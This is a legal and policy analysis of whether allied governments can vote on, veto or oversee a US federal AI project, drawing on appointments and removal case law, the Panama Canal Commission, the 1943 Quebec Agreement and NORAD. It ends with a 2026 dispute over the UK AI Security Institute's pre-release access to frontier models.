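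A voting AI board created by executive order would face a legal dispute that an act of Congress would avoid. The Appointments Clause refers to offices "established by Law", and Justice Clarence Thomas argued in *Trump v. United States* (2024) that a president therefore cannot create them. The Supreme Court has not decided whether the clause covers people who exercise significant authority in posts that no statute created, a question raised in litigation over Elon Musk's role in the Department of Government Efficiency.

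A court could set aside the decisions of an improperly appointed board. If the board ordered a company to stop a training run, for example, the company could ask a court to overturn the order, much as Lucia obtained a new hearing.

### Does the clause apply to a foreign government's own delegate?

The British official in this example held a seat in a federal agency. The clause might not apply if Britain's delegate sat on the board of an international organisation instead.

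OLC took that view in 1996, in the Justice Department's *The Constitutional Separation of Powers Between the President and Congress*. It reasoned that an officer must hold a job in the federal government. When Congress gives a federal task to a state official, it adds a duty to a job that state law created, rather than creating a new federal office. OLC applied the same reasoning to private individuals and to members of international bodies, except those the United States appoints to represent it. On this view, these people are not officers, however much federal power they receive. But OLC accepted that giving federal power to outsiders might violate other constitutional rules.

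*Seattle Master Builders v. Pacific Northwest Power Planning Council* (1986) supports this reading. The governors of four north-western states appoint the council, which plans the region's power supply, and its plans constrain a federal agency. A federal appeals court held that the council's members were not federal officers because they did not serve under federal law. The court thought it did not matter how much authority the members had over federal activity.

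OLC has not been consistent, though. In at least four opinions between 1987 and 1990, it treated anyone who exercised significant federal authority as an officer. It disavowed those opinions in 1996, then in 2007 dropped the requirement that an officer hold a federal job. In the 2007 opinion, OLC still exempted state officials, because their authority comes from a state, and left open what limits apply when power is given to someone outside the federal government. An administration could argue by analogy that a British delegate's authority comes from Britain. But OLC also warned in 2007 that Congress could not avoid the clause by hiring a contractor to supervise the Justice Department. A treaty that handed supervision of an existing national laboratory to an international board would be open to a similar objection.

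Yoo's *The New Sovereignty and the Old Constitution* (1998) made the opposing case about the Chemical Weapons Convention. The convention's inspectors work for an international organisation and may enter American sites, take samples and question staff. Congress's technology office had estimated that about 10,000 American sites might qualify for inspection. Yoo argued that the inspectors would exercise public authority over Americans without a valid appointment. The Appointments Clause exists partly so that voters know whom to blame for a bad appointment, and they can hardly hold an official in The Hague to account.

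The inspectors were a difficult example for Yoo, because *Buckley* let people without a valid appointment gather information. He could answer that entering a factory against its owner's wishes is more than gathering information. His argument applies more strongly to an AI board that can order an American company to stop training a model. It is much weaker if the board only runs the organisation's own computers and staff, because allied delegates would then be governing a shared institution, and their votes alone would not subject any American to their orders.

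Edward Swaine, in *The Constitutionality of International Delegations* (2004), was less worried than Yoo about giving power to international bodies. He argued that doing so can serve one of the Constitution's own aims, keeping power from collecting in one place. *International Delegation as Ordinary Delegation* (2012), an unsigned student note in the Harvard Law Review, argues that courts should treat transfers of power to international bodies no more strictly than transfers to domestic agencies. Stricter review, it argues, would make it harder to solve problems that no country can solve alone. The note covers only nondelegation, not the Appointments Clause, so it answers Yoo's general worry about accountability but not the claim that inspectors need a federal appointment.

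No Supreme Court holding decides between these positions. OLC's view probably fits long practice better. Since the Boundary Waters Treaty of 1909, for example, three Canadian and three American commissioners have together decided whether to allow dams that change water levels across the border. But the executive branch has changed its reasoning so often that a project should not rely on that reasoning alone. In the safest international design, the board would give orders only within the organisation, and an American officer would issue any order to an American company.

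### What became of the challenges to NAFTA's panels

Trade law offered the best chance to settle the question. Under the 1988 trade agreement with Canada, and later under NAFTA, a company could ask a five-member panel, instead of the usual federal court, to review American duties on goods that were subsidised or sold too cheaply. Each government in a dispute chose two members, and the fifth could come from either country, so foreigners could be in the majority. Panels applied American law, and the American agency had to carry out the panel's decision.

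Critics objected that the panellists exercised federal power without a proper appointment and did the work of federal judges. A federal appeals court dismissed one challenge, *American Coalition for Competitive Trade v. Clinton* (1997), because the group suing had not shown a concrete injury. American lumber producers had a better claim to injury when they sued in 2005, after panels ruled for Canada. The United States and Canada then settled their lumber dispute, and in 2006 the court dismissed the producers' case too. The agreement that replaced NAFTA in 2020 kept the panels.

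Courts have therefore neither upheld nor struck down the panels. Panellists may fall outside the clause simply because they serve for a single dispute, much like the merchant in *Auffmordt*, but a permanent AI board could not use this argument.

Congress was unsure that the panels were valid, and the statute contains a fallback. If a court strikes down the rule that makes agencies obey a panel, the president may accept the panel's decision on behalf of the United States. An AI statute could similarly treat the international board's vote as a recommendation until the energy secretary adopts it. That would solve most of the appointments problem, though allies would again depend on an American official's agreement.

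### Can the president remove the member?

A properly appointed board member's position may still be unlawful if the president cannot dismiss them. For 90 years, *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) allowed Congress to protect the members of many federal boards from dismissal, but the Supreme Court overruled it by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter from the Federal Trade Commission without giving any of the reasons the statute required. The Court held that the president must be able to remove commissioners who exercise executive power. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives that power to the president alone, and that voters can hold the president responsible only if subordinates answer to the president.

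An ally would want its member protected from dismissal, since a president frustrated with Britain, for example, could otherwise remove the British member immediately. After *Slaughter*, a statute or treaty probably cannot provide that protection on a federal board that exercises executive power.

The project's defenders might reply that an AI laboratory does not exercise executive power. The Court did not define executive power, and it noted that some federally chartered bodies, such as the Boy Scouts, have none. The commission in *Slaughter* made rules for private businesses, judged cases and sued for penalties. A board that only chose research topics would do none of these things. But the projects that allies most want to influence would have broader powers. Their boards might order a company to stop training, decide who receives a powerful model, or approve its use by the armed forces.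 Those decisions are much closer to executive power, and a federal department would carry them out.

The Federal Reserve is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court held 5–4 that the Federal Reserve's governors may keep their protection from dismissal. The majority relied on the First and Second Banks of the United States, which were independent of the president in the country's early decades. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) describes this as the only exception so far to *Slaughter*'s rule, and suggests that courts may look for similar early precedents when other agencies ask for an exception.

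A federal AI project has no such predecessor. Even if it did, the history would offer little support for seating a foreign member, because the 1791 act that created the First Bank required its directors to be American citizens.

One way Congress might give an allied member somewhat more security is to pass a statute that lets the energy secretary dismiss the member only for misconduct. *Slaughter* did not settle what protection Congress may give inferior officers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Such a statute would still be risky, because the reasoning in *Slaughter* could easily extend to allied members, and *Braidwood* relied on the health secretary's freedom to dismiss the experts.

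The other way is to let the ally choose who may fill an empty seat. In the 1790s the chief justice sat on two federal boards because of his judicial office. The Supreme Court reasoned in *Slaughter* that the president could have removed him from those boards, and that the Constitution would not be violated if the president could not then replace him with a new chief justice. Similarly, a president who dismissed Britain's member might have to choose the replacement from British nominees. The analogy is imperfect because the chief justice already held an American office, but it suggests that the president needs the power to remove a member more than a free choice of successor.

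The problem mostly disappears if the board belongs to a separate international organisation. The president must be able to recall the American representative but has no right to dismiss Britain's delegate. However, if the organisation enforced American law against private companies, opponents would argue that it was exercising executive power outside the president's control.

### The Panama Canal Commission

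Foreign nationals have voted on the board of a federal agency. From October 1979 to the end of 1999, the Panama Canal Commission ran the canal with a board of five Americans and four Panamanians.

The arrangement came from a treaty that President Carter signed with Panama in September 1977 and the Senate approved in April 1978 by 68 to 32. The United States would hand over the canal at the end of 1999. Until then, an American government agency would run it under American law. Panama would propose its four board members, and the United States would appoint them. If Panama asked to remove one of its nationals, the United States had to agree. If the United States wanted to remove one, the two governments had to consult first to reach agreement, and Panama would propose a successor.

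The Panama Canal Act of 1979 placed the Panama Canal Commission within the executive branch. The president appointed its five American and four Panamanian members, all of whom served at his pleasure. The Americans also needed the Senate's consent. A quorum was a majority of the board, and a majority of those present had to be American. The act required the American members to vote as the secretary of defence directed. The Panamanian members could vote, but they could not outvote a united American side.

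| Question | Panama Canal Commission | What an ally might want from an AI board |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the foreign members? | The president, from Panama's nominees | The allied government |
| Who can remove them? | The president, after consulting Panama | Only the allied government |
| Can they outvote the Americans? | No | Yes, at least on major decisions |
| Are the American votes independent? | No, the defence secretary directed them | Perhaps, so that argument could change votes |

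The Panama Canal Commission is strong evidence that a foreign national may hold a voting seat in a federal agency. The Senate approved the arrangement by treaty, both houses wrote it into a statute, and four presidents worked with it over twenty years. Panamanians also held the top management post, administrator, from 1990, when the Senate confirmed Gilberto Guardia, a Panamanian engineer, as the law required. The United States still exercised control over the appointment, and in 1989 President George H. W. Bush rejected the candidate proposed by Manuel Noriega's government.

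The Panama Canal Commission is much weaker evidence for letting allies control an AI project. The Supreme Court never reviewed the Panamanian seats on the commission's board, so the example is a precedent only in practice. The features in the middle column of the table all helped keep the board under the president's control. The situation was also unusual, because the United States was running a canal on Panamanian land and had already promised to give it up. Setting tolls and dredging channels is much less sensitive than deciding whether to release a model that could find flaws in military networks.

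The Panama example suggests that a statute could lawfully create a board with an American majority and let allies nominate the other members, whom the president would appoint and could remove. Forethought's proposal to give the United States 52 percent of the vote is similar for ordinary decisions, but its two-thirds rule for major decisions would give allies more power than Panama had.

### Citizenship, oaths and foreign salaries

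The Constitution requires presidents and members of Congress to be citizens, but it sets no such rule for appointed officers. Guardia's confirmation is consistent with that. Most obstacles to appointing a foreigner are statutes and executive orders, which Congress or the president can change.

A 1976 executive order reserves jobs in the competitive civil service, which hires through a common process, for US citizens and nationals. Board members appointed by the president are usually outside that service. Congress's yearly spending laws also forbid agencies, with some exceptions, to pay noncitizens who work in the continental United States. An unpaid board member from an allied country might avoid that rule, but a statute creating the seat should include an exemption. The statute should also deal with the criminal laws that stop federal officials from taking a second salary for their government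 work or acting as agents of a foreign government.

The oath of office also needs attention, because federal officers ordinarily swear "true faith and allegiance" to the Constitution, which a serving British official could hardly do. The Panama Canal Act required board members to swear only that they would carry out their duties faithfully.

The Foreign Emoluments Clause bars anyone who holds an "Office of Profit or Trust" under the United States from accepting a payment, gift, office or title from a foreign state without the consent of Congress. A British civil servant who joined a federal board and stayed on Britain's payroll would violate the clause by accepting that salary. A purely advisory role would probably be allowed. OLC concluded in 2005 that a member of the President's Council on Bioethics held no such office, because the council only gave advice.

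Congress can allow a foreign official to serve as a voting member by consenting in the founding statute. It did something similar in 1997, when Panama wanted the Panama Canal Commission's Panamanian administrator, Alberto Alemán Zubieta, to also lead its new canal authority. Congress consented to his holding both posts during the handover, on condition that Panama paid him no salary for the second. An allied official on an AI board would need broader permission, because the seat is meant for someone who still works for another government.

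## Can an allied government be given a veto?

An ally with one seat on a board can be outvoted, so a government worried about a dangerous training run would probably ask for a veto. A president can probably promise to seek an ally's consent before making decisions already within the president's authority, but courts are unlikely to enforce that promise. Congress can probably make allied consent a legal condition of many civilian decisions, but handing the decisions themselves to a joint body would be much riskier legally. The president's command of the armed forces complicates any veto over military use.

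### Promised vetoes, statutory vetoes and joint control

Suppose the federal project has trained a powerful model, the energy secretary wants to release it, and Britain objects. Whether Britain can block the release depends on the kind of veto it holds.

Under a **promised veto**, the president tells Britain that the United States will not release such a model without British consent, but the secretary keeps full legal power to release it anyway. If that happened, Britain could protest and, if the promise was a binding agreement, accuse the United States of breaking international law. After *Medellín*, an American court would be very unlikely to stop the release.

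Congress would create a **statutory veto** by passing a law that lets the secretary release certain models only if Britain agrees. A release without British consent would then be unlawful, and a company injured by the release could ask a court to set it aside. Britain still could not make the secretary release a model that the secretary wanted to keep secret.

Under **joint control**, a board of American and allied delegates decides, and the secretary must carry out the decision. The board could block a release or order one against the secretary's wishes. Courts have been much more willing to let outsiders block federal action than to let them order it.

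Under Forethought's rule, major decisions need the support of two thirds of the founding members. If the members vote only on how the organisation uses its own computers, the allies can block the organisation's decisions but not the US government's. If the United States also promises not to train comparable models elsewhere, the allies gain a veto over US policy too.

A promise to honor an ally's veto raises few constitutional problems because it transfers no legal power, but the secretary must still perform any duty a statute imposes, even if the ally objects.

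A department could also break the law by following the promise too mechanically. In *U.S. Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), the Federal Communications Commission had let state regulators decide which parts of established telephone companies' networks had to be leased to rivals. A federal appeals court held that an agency may not pass its decisions to outsiders unless Congress has clearly allowed it. The court worried that voters would not know whom to hold responsible, and that outsiders might not share the agency's national perspective.

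The court accepted that an agency may take outside advice. An agency with broad discretion over permits may also require another government's approval before granting one, if that government's decision is reasonably connected to the agency's own. An earlier court had let the Interior Department require a tribe's consent before a railway crossed the tribe's land. By analogy, the Energy Department could probably require British consent before it released a model trained on British patients' records. A British veto over every release would stretch this exception too far, so it would need an act of Congress.

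### When outsiders may stop federal action

Congress can give outsiders more power than an agency can give them, but it is limited by nondelegation, the rule against handing federal lawmaking power to others. This rule is much stricter for private bodies than for federal agencies. Congress has to give agencies an "intelligible principle" to follow, and the Supreme Court has struck down federal laws under that test only twice, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Privatization and the Constitution*.

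In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let a majority of the coal producers and miners in a region set working hours and minimum wages for the rest. The Court objected that the people making the rules were private competitors of those who had to obey them. Three years later, in *Currin v. Wallace*, it upheld a law that let tobacco growers block regulation of their market but not write the regulation themselves. The agriculture secretary could regulate a market only if two thirds of the growers who voted were in favour.

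Two later cases come closer to an allied veto because they involve a veto held by another government. A 1988 law on tribal casinos forbids the interior secretary to allow gambling on certain newly acquired land unless the state's governor agrees. Federal appeals courts upheld the governor's veto in *Confederated Tribes of Siletz Indians v. United States* (1997) and *Lac Courte Oreilles Band v. United States* (2004). They reasoned that Congress may make federal action depend on the approval of someone outside the federal government. These rulings are probably the best judicial support for a statutory allied veto, though they bind only the courts in their own circuits. Their reasoning also might not extend to a British prime minister, who, unlike a governor, does not swear to support the Constitution.

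The dispute over Amtrak suggests how an agency can share power with a body with its own interests. A 2008 law required Amtrak and the Federal Railroad Administration to write performance standards together, which affected the freight railways whose tracks Amtrak uses. If the two could not agree, an arbitrator could decide. After the Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that Amtrak is governmental, a federal appeals court held that the law violated due process because it let a self-interested company regulate its competitors. In 2018 the same court removed the arbitrator and upheld the rest. This left Amtrak able to block a standard but not to impose one without the agency's agreement.

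Due process could matter for an AI veto too. Britain and Japan have their own AI companies, and an American laboratory might argue that an ally had blocked its model to protect a competitor. Congress could reduce that risk by allowing a veto only on listed safety grounds and requiring written reasons.

Opponents would also argue that a statutory veto interferes with the president's control of the executive branch. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), the Court struck down a law that made local police check gun buyers, partly because the president had no real control over the officers who carried it out. The Court's broad view of presidential control in *Slaughter* strengthens that argument. Defenders could answer that Britain would not be carrying out American law, only withholding consent to something Congress could have banned altogether. That answer seems persuasive for a civilian release,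 but the Supreme Court has never considered it for a foreign government.

### When a joint body decides

The most relevant case on joint control arose from the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to protect the ozone layer. The treaty phased out methyl bromide, a pesticide, except for critical uses that the member countries approve at later meetings. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the Environmental Protection Agency for allowing more of the chemical than the decisions made at those meetings permitted.

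In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a federal appeals court held that an international body's decisions were not law that an American court could enforce. If they were, the body could have changed American law without a new vote in Congress or the Senate, which the court thought would raise serious constitutional questions about delegation. The court avoided those questions by treating the decisions as political commitments between governments. It is therefore unsettled whether Congress could have made them binding by saying so clearly.

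In *Defenders of Wildlife v. Gutierrez* (2008), a case about shipping lanes and endangered whales, the same court warned that the Coast Guard could not hand its decisions to the International Maritime Organization without affirmative evidence that Congress intended this. Zaring observes in *Sovereignty mismatch and the new administrative law* that challengers have done better with this argument against agencies than with nondelegation arguments against Congress. At a minimum, a joint AI board with binding powers would need express authorization in a statute or treaty.

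*FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) suggests that an advisory role would be safer than a veto. Telephone carriers pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, schools and poorer households. A private company estimates how much money the fund needs, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimate to set the carriers' payments. Under the commission's rules, the resulting rate takes effect if the commission does nothing for fourteen days. The Supreme Court upheld the system 6–3 because the company only advises and the commission keeps the final decision.

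A joint AI board could work similarly. Its decision to pause a training run might take effect unless the energy secretary rejected it within fourteen days. Allies would gain some influence, since the secretary would have to overrule them openly, but they would not have a veto.

Atomic energy law goes further by giving way to international arrangements made after August 1954. Under *Effect of international arrangements* (2021), a provision of the U.S. Code, any part of the atomic energy statute, or any action of the federal atomic agency, has no force while it conflicts with such an arrangement. However, the statute defines an arrangement as a treaty or an agreement that Congress has approved. An AI law could borrow this approach to give a founding agreement priority over a department's decisions, but that would not settle whether a board's later votes could have the same effect.

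### Is a foreign government different from other outsiders?

None of the Supreme Court's delegation cases involved a foreign government with a veto. Some scholars think foreign governments should get less power than domestic outsiders, or none.

Larkin, a lawyer at the conservative Heritage Foundation, takes the strictest view in *The Dynamic Incorporation of Foreign Law*. He considers it absurd that the United States would give a foreign government legal authority over Americans. He mainly criticizes the Lacey Act, which makes it a federal crime to import animals or plants taken in violation of another country's law. A foreign legislature can therefore change what counts as a crime in the United States. He argues that a law that can send people to prison should be easy to find, written in English and understandable to an ordinary person.

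The Lacey Act can be harsh. In *United States v. McNab* (2003), a federal appeals court upheld the convictions of lobster importers for breaking Honduran rules, even though Honduras had since declared one of the rules invalid. But in cases including *United States v. Rioseco* (1988), courts have rejected the claim that the act unlawfully delegates power to foreign governments. Larkin's concern about fair warning is also much weaker for an AI veto, because the allied government would give a federal department a written answer about a particular model. His sovereignty objection still applies, though Congress has never treated it as an absolute rule.

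In *Medellín and the Future of International Delegation*, McGinnis (2009) would let international bodies make decisions that bind Americans only if two thirds of the Senate approved the arrangement as a treaty. He argues that foreign officials work less openly than domestic ones and do not answer to American voters, and that the higher threshold would make the government think harder before giving them power. He sees no serious constitutional problem if a foreign decision creates only an international duty, because American politicians must still choose whether to carry it out.

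Under McGinnis's approach, a promised veto would be lawful, but joint control with direct legal force would need a treaty. A statutory veto is harder to classify because Congress would have written the condition itself, but a British refusal would immediately limit what an American official could do. The same approach leads him to think that the NAFTA trade panels, which Congress approved by statute, may be unconstitutional. He presents the treaty requirement as a plausible reading and accepts that he cannot prove it in a short essay.

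The Harvard Law Review note on international delegation rejects any such stricter rule for foreign bodies. Some support for leniency comes from *United States v. Curtiss-Wright* (1936), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that let the president ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay and said that Congress may delegate more freely in foreign affairs. Justice Brett Kavanaugh made a similar point about national security in a separate opinion in *Consumers' Research*. But both opinions concerned power given to the president, whom Americans elect.

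Accountability seems a better basis for distinguishing among these arrangements. If Congress lets Britain block the release of one defined class of models, voters know who granted the veto, and Congress can repeal it. Voters would find it much harder to assign responsibility for a series of binding orders from a board on which several governments vote in secret.

### Military uses

As commander in chief, a president may accept limits on how the Pentagon uses a model, but it is less clear that Congress can impose a limit that depends on a foreign government's consent.

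In 1996, OLC reviewed a House bill that would have restricted spending on American troops under the operational control of the United Nations, meaning the UN's authority to direct them in a particular mission. OLC took a broad view of the president's power and concluded that the bill was unconstitutional, because the president alone chooses who directs American forces in the field. OLC was defending the president's freedom to share control with foreigners, but its reasoning also suggests that Congress cannot force the president to share it. On that view, a statute requiring British consent before the Pentagon used a model in combat would probably be invalid.

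There is a good case against OLC's position. The Constitution lets Congress raise armies and make rules for them. In *Little v. Barreme* (1804), the Supreme Court held a navy captain liable for seizing a ship that had left a French port, even though he was following the president's orders, because Congress had authorised the seizure only of ships sailing to French ports. David Barron and Martin Lederman, in *The Commander in Chief at the Lowest Ebb* (2008), argued from a long history of such statutes that Congress can regulate how presidents conduct wars.

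Congress would have a stronger legal position if it banned a defined use itself, as it did when it implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention. A ban on letting a model launch nuclear weapons, for example, would leave no wartime decision to a foreign government. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel might still object, but Congress could rely on its own powers over the armed forces.

Presidents have often given foreign commanders temporary control of American troops. American divisions fought under French command in 1918, and foreign generals have frequently directed Americans in NATO. Zaring notes that nobody has successfully challenged the NATO arrangement in court. In 1995, Michael New, an army medic, refused to wear United Nations insignia for a mission to Macedonia. A court-martial convicted him, and the military appeals courts declined to decide whether the mission was lawful.

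President Clinton's 1994 directive on peacekeeping allowed foreign commanders to direct American units for particular missions but left the president in command. American officers could still report to their own superiors, and the president could withdraw the troops at any time. An allied role in the military use of AI would be easiest to defend on the same terms.

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) is the most lasting example. The United States and Canada created this joint command to warn of attacks and defend the continent's airspace, and set its terms in a 1958 exchange of diplomatic notes. Its American commander and Canadian deputy answer to both governments, and both governments must approve each appointment. In 2006 the two countries extended the agreement indefinitely, though either may leave on a year's notice.

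NORAD has not given Canada a veto over American defence. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Prime Minister John Diefenbaker waited about two days before formally putting Canadian forces on higher alert. American forces went on higher alert without waiting for them. In 2005 Canada declined to join the American missile defence system, so NORAD continued to share warnings of missile attacks while an American command controlled the interceptors. The countries in a joint AI project could likewise test a model together while each decided separately how its own forces used it.

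Allies have had stronger vetoes over weapons on their own territory. In 1952 Churchill and Truman affirmed that the use of American bases in Britain in an emergency would be a joint decision. In 1958 the United States supplied Thor nuclear missiles to Britain. British crews operated them, but an American officer held the key that armed the warhead, so neither country could launch one alone. Britain could refuse the use of its territory, and the United States gave up no power at home. An ally that hosted the project's data centres would have similar leverage over those sites.

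### The British veto over the atomic bomb

The United States once promised an ally a veto over the use of a technology the American government was building. Roosevelt and Churchill signed the *Quebec Agreement* on August 19, 1943, to combine their countries' work on the atomic bomb. They promised not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent". Neither country could share information about the work with others unless both agreed. In return, Churchill let the American president set the terms for Britain's commercial use of atomic energy after the war.

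The Quebec Agreement also created a Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian. The committee was to agree the programme of work, allocate scarce materials and settle disputes about the agreement, "subject to the control of the respective Governments". It met only eight times in the next two years, while an American general, Leslie Groves, ran the Manhattan Project day to day. The committee was therefore a weak form of joint control, and Britain's main legal gain was the promise to seek its consent.

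Britain gave that consent with little argument. According to *Britain and Hiroshima* (Hymans, 2009), Field Marshal Henry Maitland Wilson told London on April 30, 1945 that the Americans would soon need to know British views. Churchill and Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge of the British project, briefly discussed what form the answer should take, and Churchill initialled his approval on July 1.

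Three days later, Wilson told the committee at the Pentagon that Britain agreed to the use of the bomb against Japan, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945). This was twelve days before the first test of an atomic bomb. The Americans had followed the procedure, but because Britain agreed, nobody learned whether they would have accepted a refusal.

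Roosevelt had strong legal grounds to make this promise, because he was commander in chief in a world war and the promise concerned a weapon his own forces would use. Even so, the veto was only a promise, and no American court would have stopped Truman from using the bomb without British consent.

Congress did not know about the secret wartime promises when it passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, known as the McMahon Act. The act placed atomic energy under a civilian commission and tightly restricted what the government could tell other countries. It barred exchanges about industrial uses until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. The act gave way only to later treaties and international agreements approved by Congress, so it did not protect the wartime promises.

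The British believed they had a right to more. In November 1945 Truman had signed a memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers that called for "full and effective cooperation". Clement Attlee, Churchill's successor, thought this covered the information Britain needed to build its own reactors. Truman replied that it covered only basic science, according to Arneson's State Department history, *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*. Once the McMahon Act took effect, even a president who agreed with Attlee would have needed Congress to change the law.

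Members of the congressional Joint Committee on Atomic Energy first heard of the Quebec Agreement in May 1947 and were dismayed that it gave Britain a veto. In November, Senators Arthur Vandenberg and Bourke Hickenlooper discussed the agreement with Robert Lovett, the under secretary of state. Lovett explained that Britain had wanted the veto partly because an American atomic attack in Europe could expose it to reprisals. He planned to scrap the veto and obtain most of Britain's uranium stockpile.

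Britain also needed Marshall Plan aid, and Congress controlled that money, so the senators did not need to challenge the agreement in court. *Memorandum of Conversation, by the Secretary of Defense (Forrestal)* reports that Vandenberg warned he would seek conditions on the aid if Lovett failed.

The Americans chose to end the agreement informally. In December, Lovett suggested recording the new terms in an agreed minute, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1947). The three governments adopted this *modus vivendi*, or working arrangement, on January 7, 1948. It cancelled their earlier atomic agreements, with a few exceptions. The State Department's *1952 FRUS Staff Study* (1952) later confirmed that it contained nothing about using the bomb. The committee survived to allocate uranium and discuss cooperation. The United States got all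 the uranium produced in the Belgian Congo for two years, and Britain received information in agreed areas as far as the McMahon Act allowed.

In *Statement by the Under Secretary of State (Lovett)*, Lovett (1948) told the Joint Committee that his legal advisers did not think such an informal, interim arrangement needed the Senate's approval. He contrasted it with the "mysterious under-cover arrangements" of the war. The executive branch thus made and ended an allied veto without a vote in either house, though by 1948 it was at least telling the responsible committee.

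Truman briefly revived part of the promise. In December 1950, after his remarks about the atomic bomb and the Korean War alarmed Britain, he told Attlee that he would not consider using the bomb without consulting the United Kingdom. Attlee asked whether to put this in writing, but Truman refused, saying that writing down a man's word did not make it any better, according to Jessup (1950), *Memorandum for the Record by the Ambassador at Large (Jessup)*. Truman's advisers had recommended that he make no commitment restricting American action.

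The next day, Truman and his advisers drafted a weaker public statement. It expressed his hope that the bomb would never be needed and his desire to keep Attlee informed. American officials left the promise to consult out of their official record and asked the British to delete it from theirs. The British removed it from the copy they exchanged with Washington but kept it in their own files.

Britain began to recover some access to atomic information in 1951, when Congress passed Public Law 235. The law let the government give certain restricted data to other nations if the president made a formal determination and informed the Joint Committee, but Congress did not restore the British veto.

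## What oversight can allies have without a vote or a veto?

An ally can learn a great deal about a project and influence it without being able to block decisions. The United States can consult the ally before decisions, let its officials observe meetings or work inside the project, give it models to test, and admit its inspectors to data centres. A president can arrange most of this under existing law. The main exception is inspecting a company's site without the company's consent, which requires a statute and usually a warrant.

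| Role | What permits it today | When it becomes a share in the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | The president's power over diplomacy | The United States may not act until the ally agrees or finishes its review |
| Observers | A department's control over its own meetings | The observer votes, or the board cannot meet without the observer |
| Liaison and exchange officers | For defence, a statute on personnel exchanges; elsewhere, departments' own rules and agreements | The visitor can commit federal money or give binding orders |
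| Testing before release | The developer's consent, as long as the executive branch does not object | The developer needs a passing result to release the model |
| On-site inspection | The owner's consent, or a statute with a warrant procedure | Inspectors can halt work, or work needs their certificate |

### Consultation and visiting staff

NATO is a long-standing example of consultation. In 1962 the United States told its allies that it would consult them before using nuclear weapons, if time and circumstances allowed. In 1966 the alliance created a Nuclear Planning Group to discuss nuclear policy. The president still decided whether to use American weapons. A similar promise could cover the release of powerful AI models, with an exception for emergencies.

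If Congress turned that promise into a statutory duty, it should add a deadline, because otherwise an ally could block a release by never finishing its review. A standing committee of allied officials that gave a department collective advice might also fall under the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972, which generally requires public notice and open meetings. The department could close meetings on classified subjects, but it would be simpler for Congress to exempt the committee.

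Allied staff inside the project would see more than a committee would. They could be liaison officers, who represent their own government, or exchange officers, who do a job for the American hosts. A federal statute lets the secretary of defence make exchange agreements with friendly countries, with each government generally paying the people it sends. The statute forbids exchange staff to swear allegiance to the host country or hold an official capacity in its government. A British engineer could test models in a Pentagon project, but the statute would not support giving that engineer a seat on the project's board. For a civilian project, the Energy Department could admit allied staff under the access rules its laboratories already use to host foreign researchers.

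An ally can gain a lot by placing scientists inside a project, as Britain did in the Manhattan Project. About two dozen scientists from the British mission worked at Los Alamos, and their knowledge helped Britain build its own bomb after Congress cut off cooperation in 1946. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, also passed the design of the American bomb to the Soviet Union.

### The dispute over Britain's AI Security Institute

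An ally can check a developer's safety claims for itself by testing the model. Britain set up its AI Security Institute in 2023 to do this kind of testing. The institute has no regulatory role, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and the leading American developers have voluntarily given it early access.

The US government's own testing also depends on agreements with AI developers. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced memoranda in 2024 that gave a Commerce Department institute access to major OpenAI and Anthropic models before and after release. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the department reached agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. Martijn Rasser, from a think tank that Eric Schmidt founded, complained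 that the country still had no "statutory, predictable process" for evaluating such models, according to TechCentral.ie.

The British institute lost some of its access in September 2026, when Anthropic released its Mythos 5.1 model only to a set of American organisations. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that the company had never before left the institute out of its pre-release testing. Anthropic did not explain the decision at first, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Withholds Mythos 5.1 From UK Agency* (2026).

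On September 24 Politico reported a likely reason. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until the US government had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, cites an unnamed senior US official who said the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners received the models. The official also said the developers were American companies and "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". That claim is hard to reconcile with the institute's earlier access to Anthropic's models.

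A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, and the institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that it lacked access to Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said it was working with the US government to extend access to international partners. The request also covered models that the two companies launched on September 22, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, according to Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026).

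The administration reversed its position within weeks. On October 11 the Telegraph reported that developers could again share unreleased models with the institute. The change followed private lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026). President Trump's representatives did not immediately comment (The Straits Times, *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models*, 2026). In a speech the next day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, Narayan said that Britain would "legislate wherever necessary" to keep the public safe. By December the AI Security Institute had published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which includes tests of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off.

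Butcher writes that the White House "ordered" the companies to stop sharing, but the other reports describe a request. An order needs legal authority, and none of these reports identifies a statute or formal order behind the White House's action. Companies may lawfully refuse a request, though the June export controls gave Anthropic good reason to comply.

Britain had no legal right to the models, so it could not have gone to an American court to recover its access. It regained access by persuading the same executive branch that had interrupted it. The institute lost access for only weeks, but three new models reached the market in that time.

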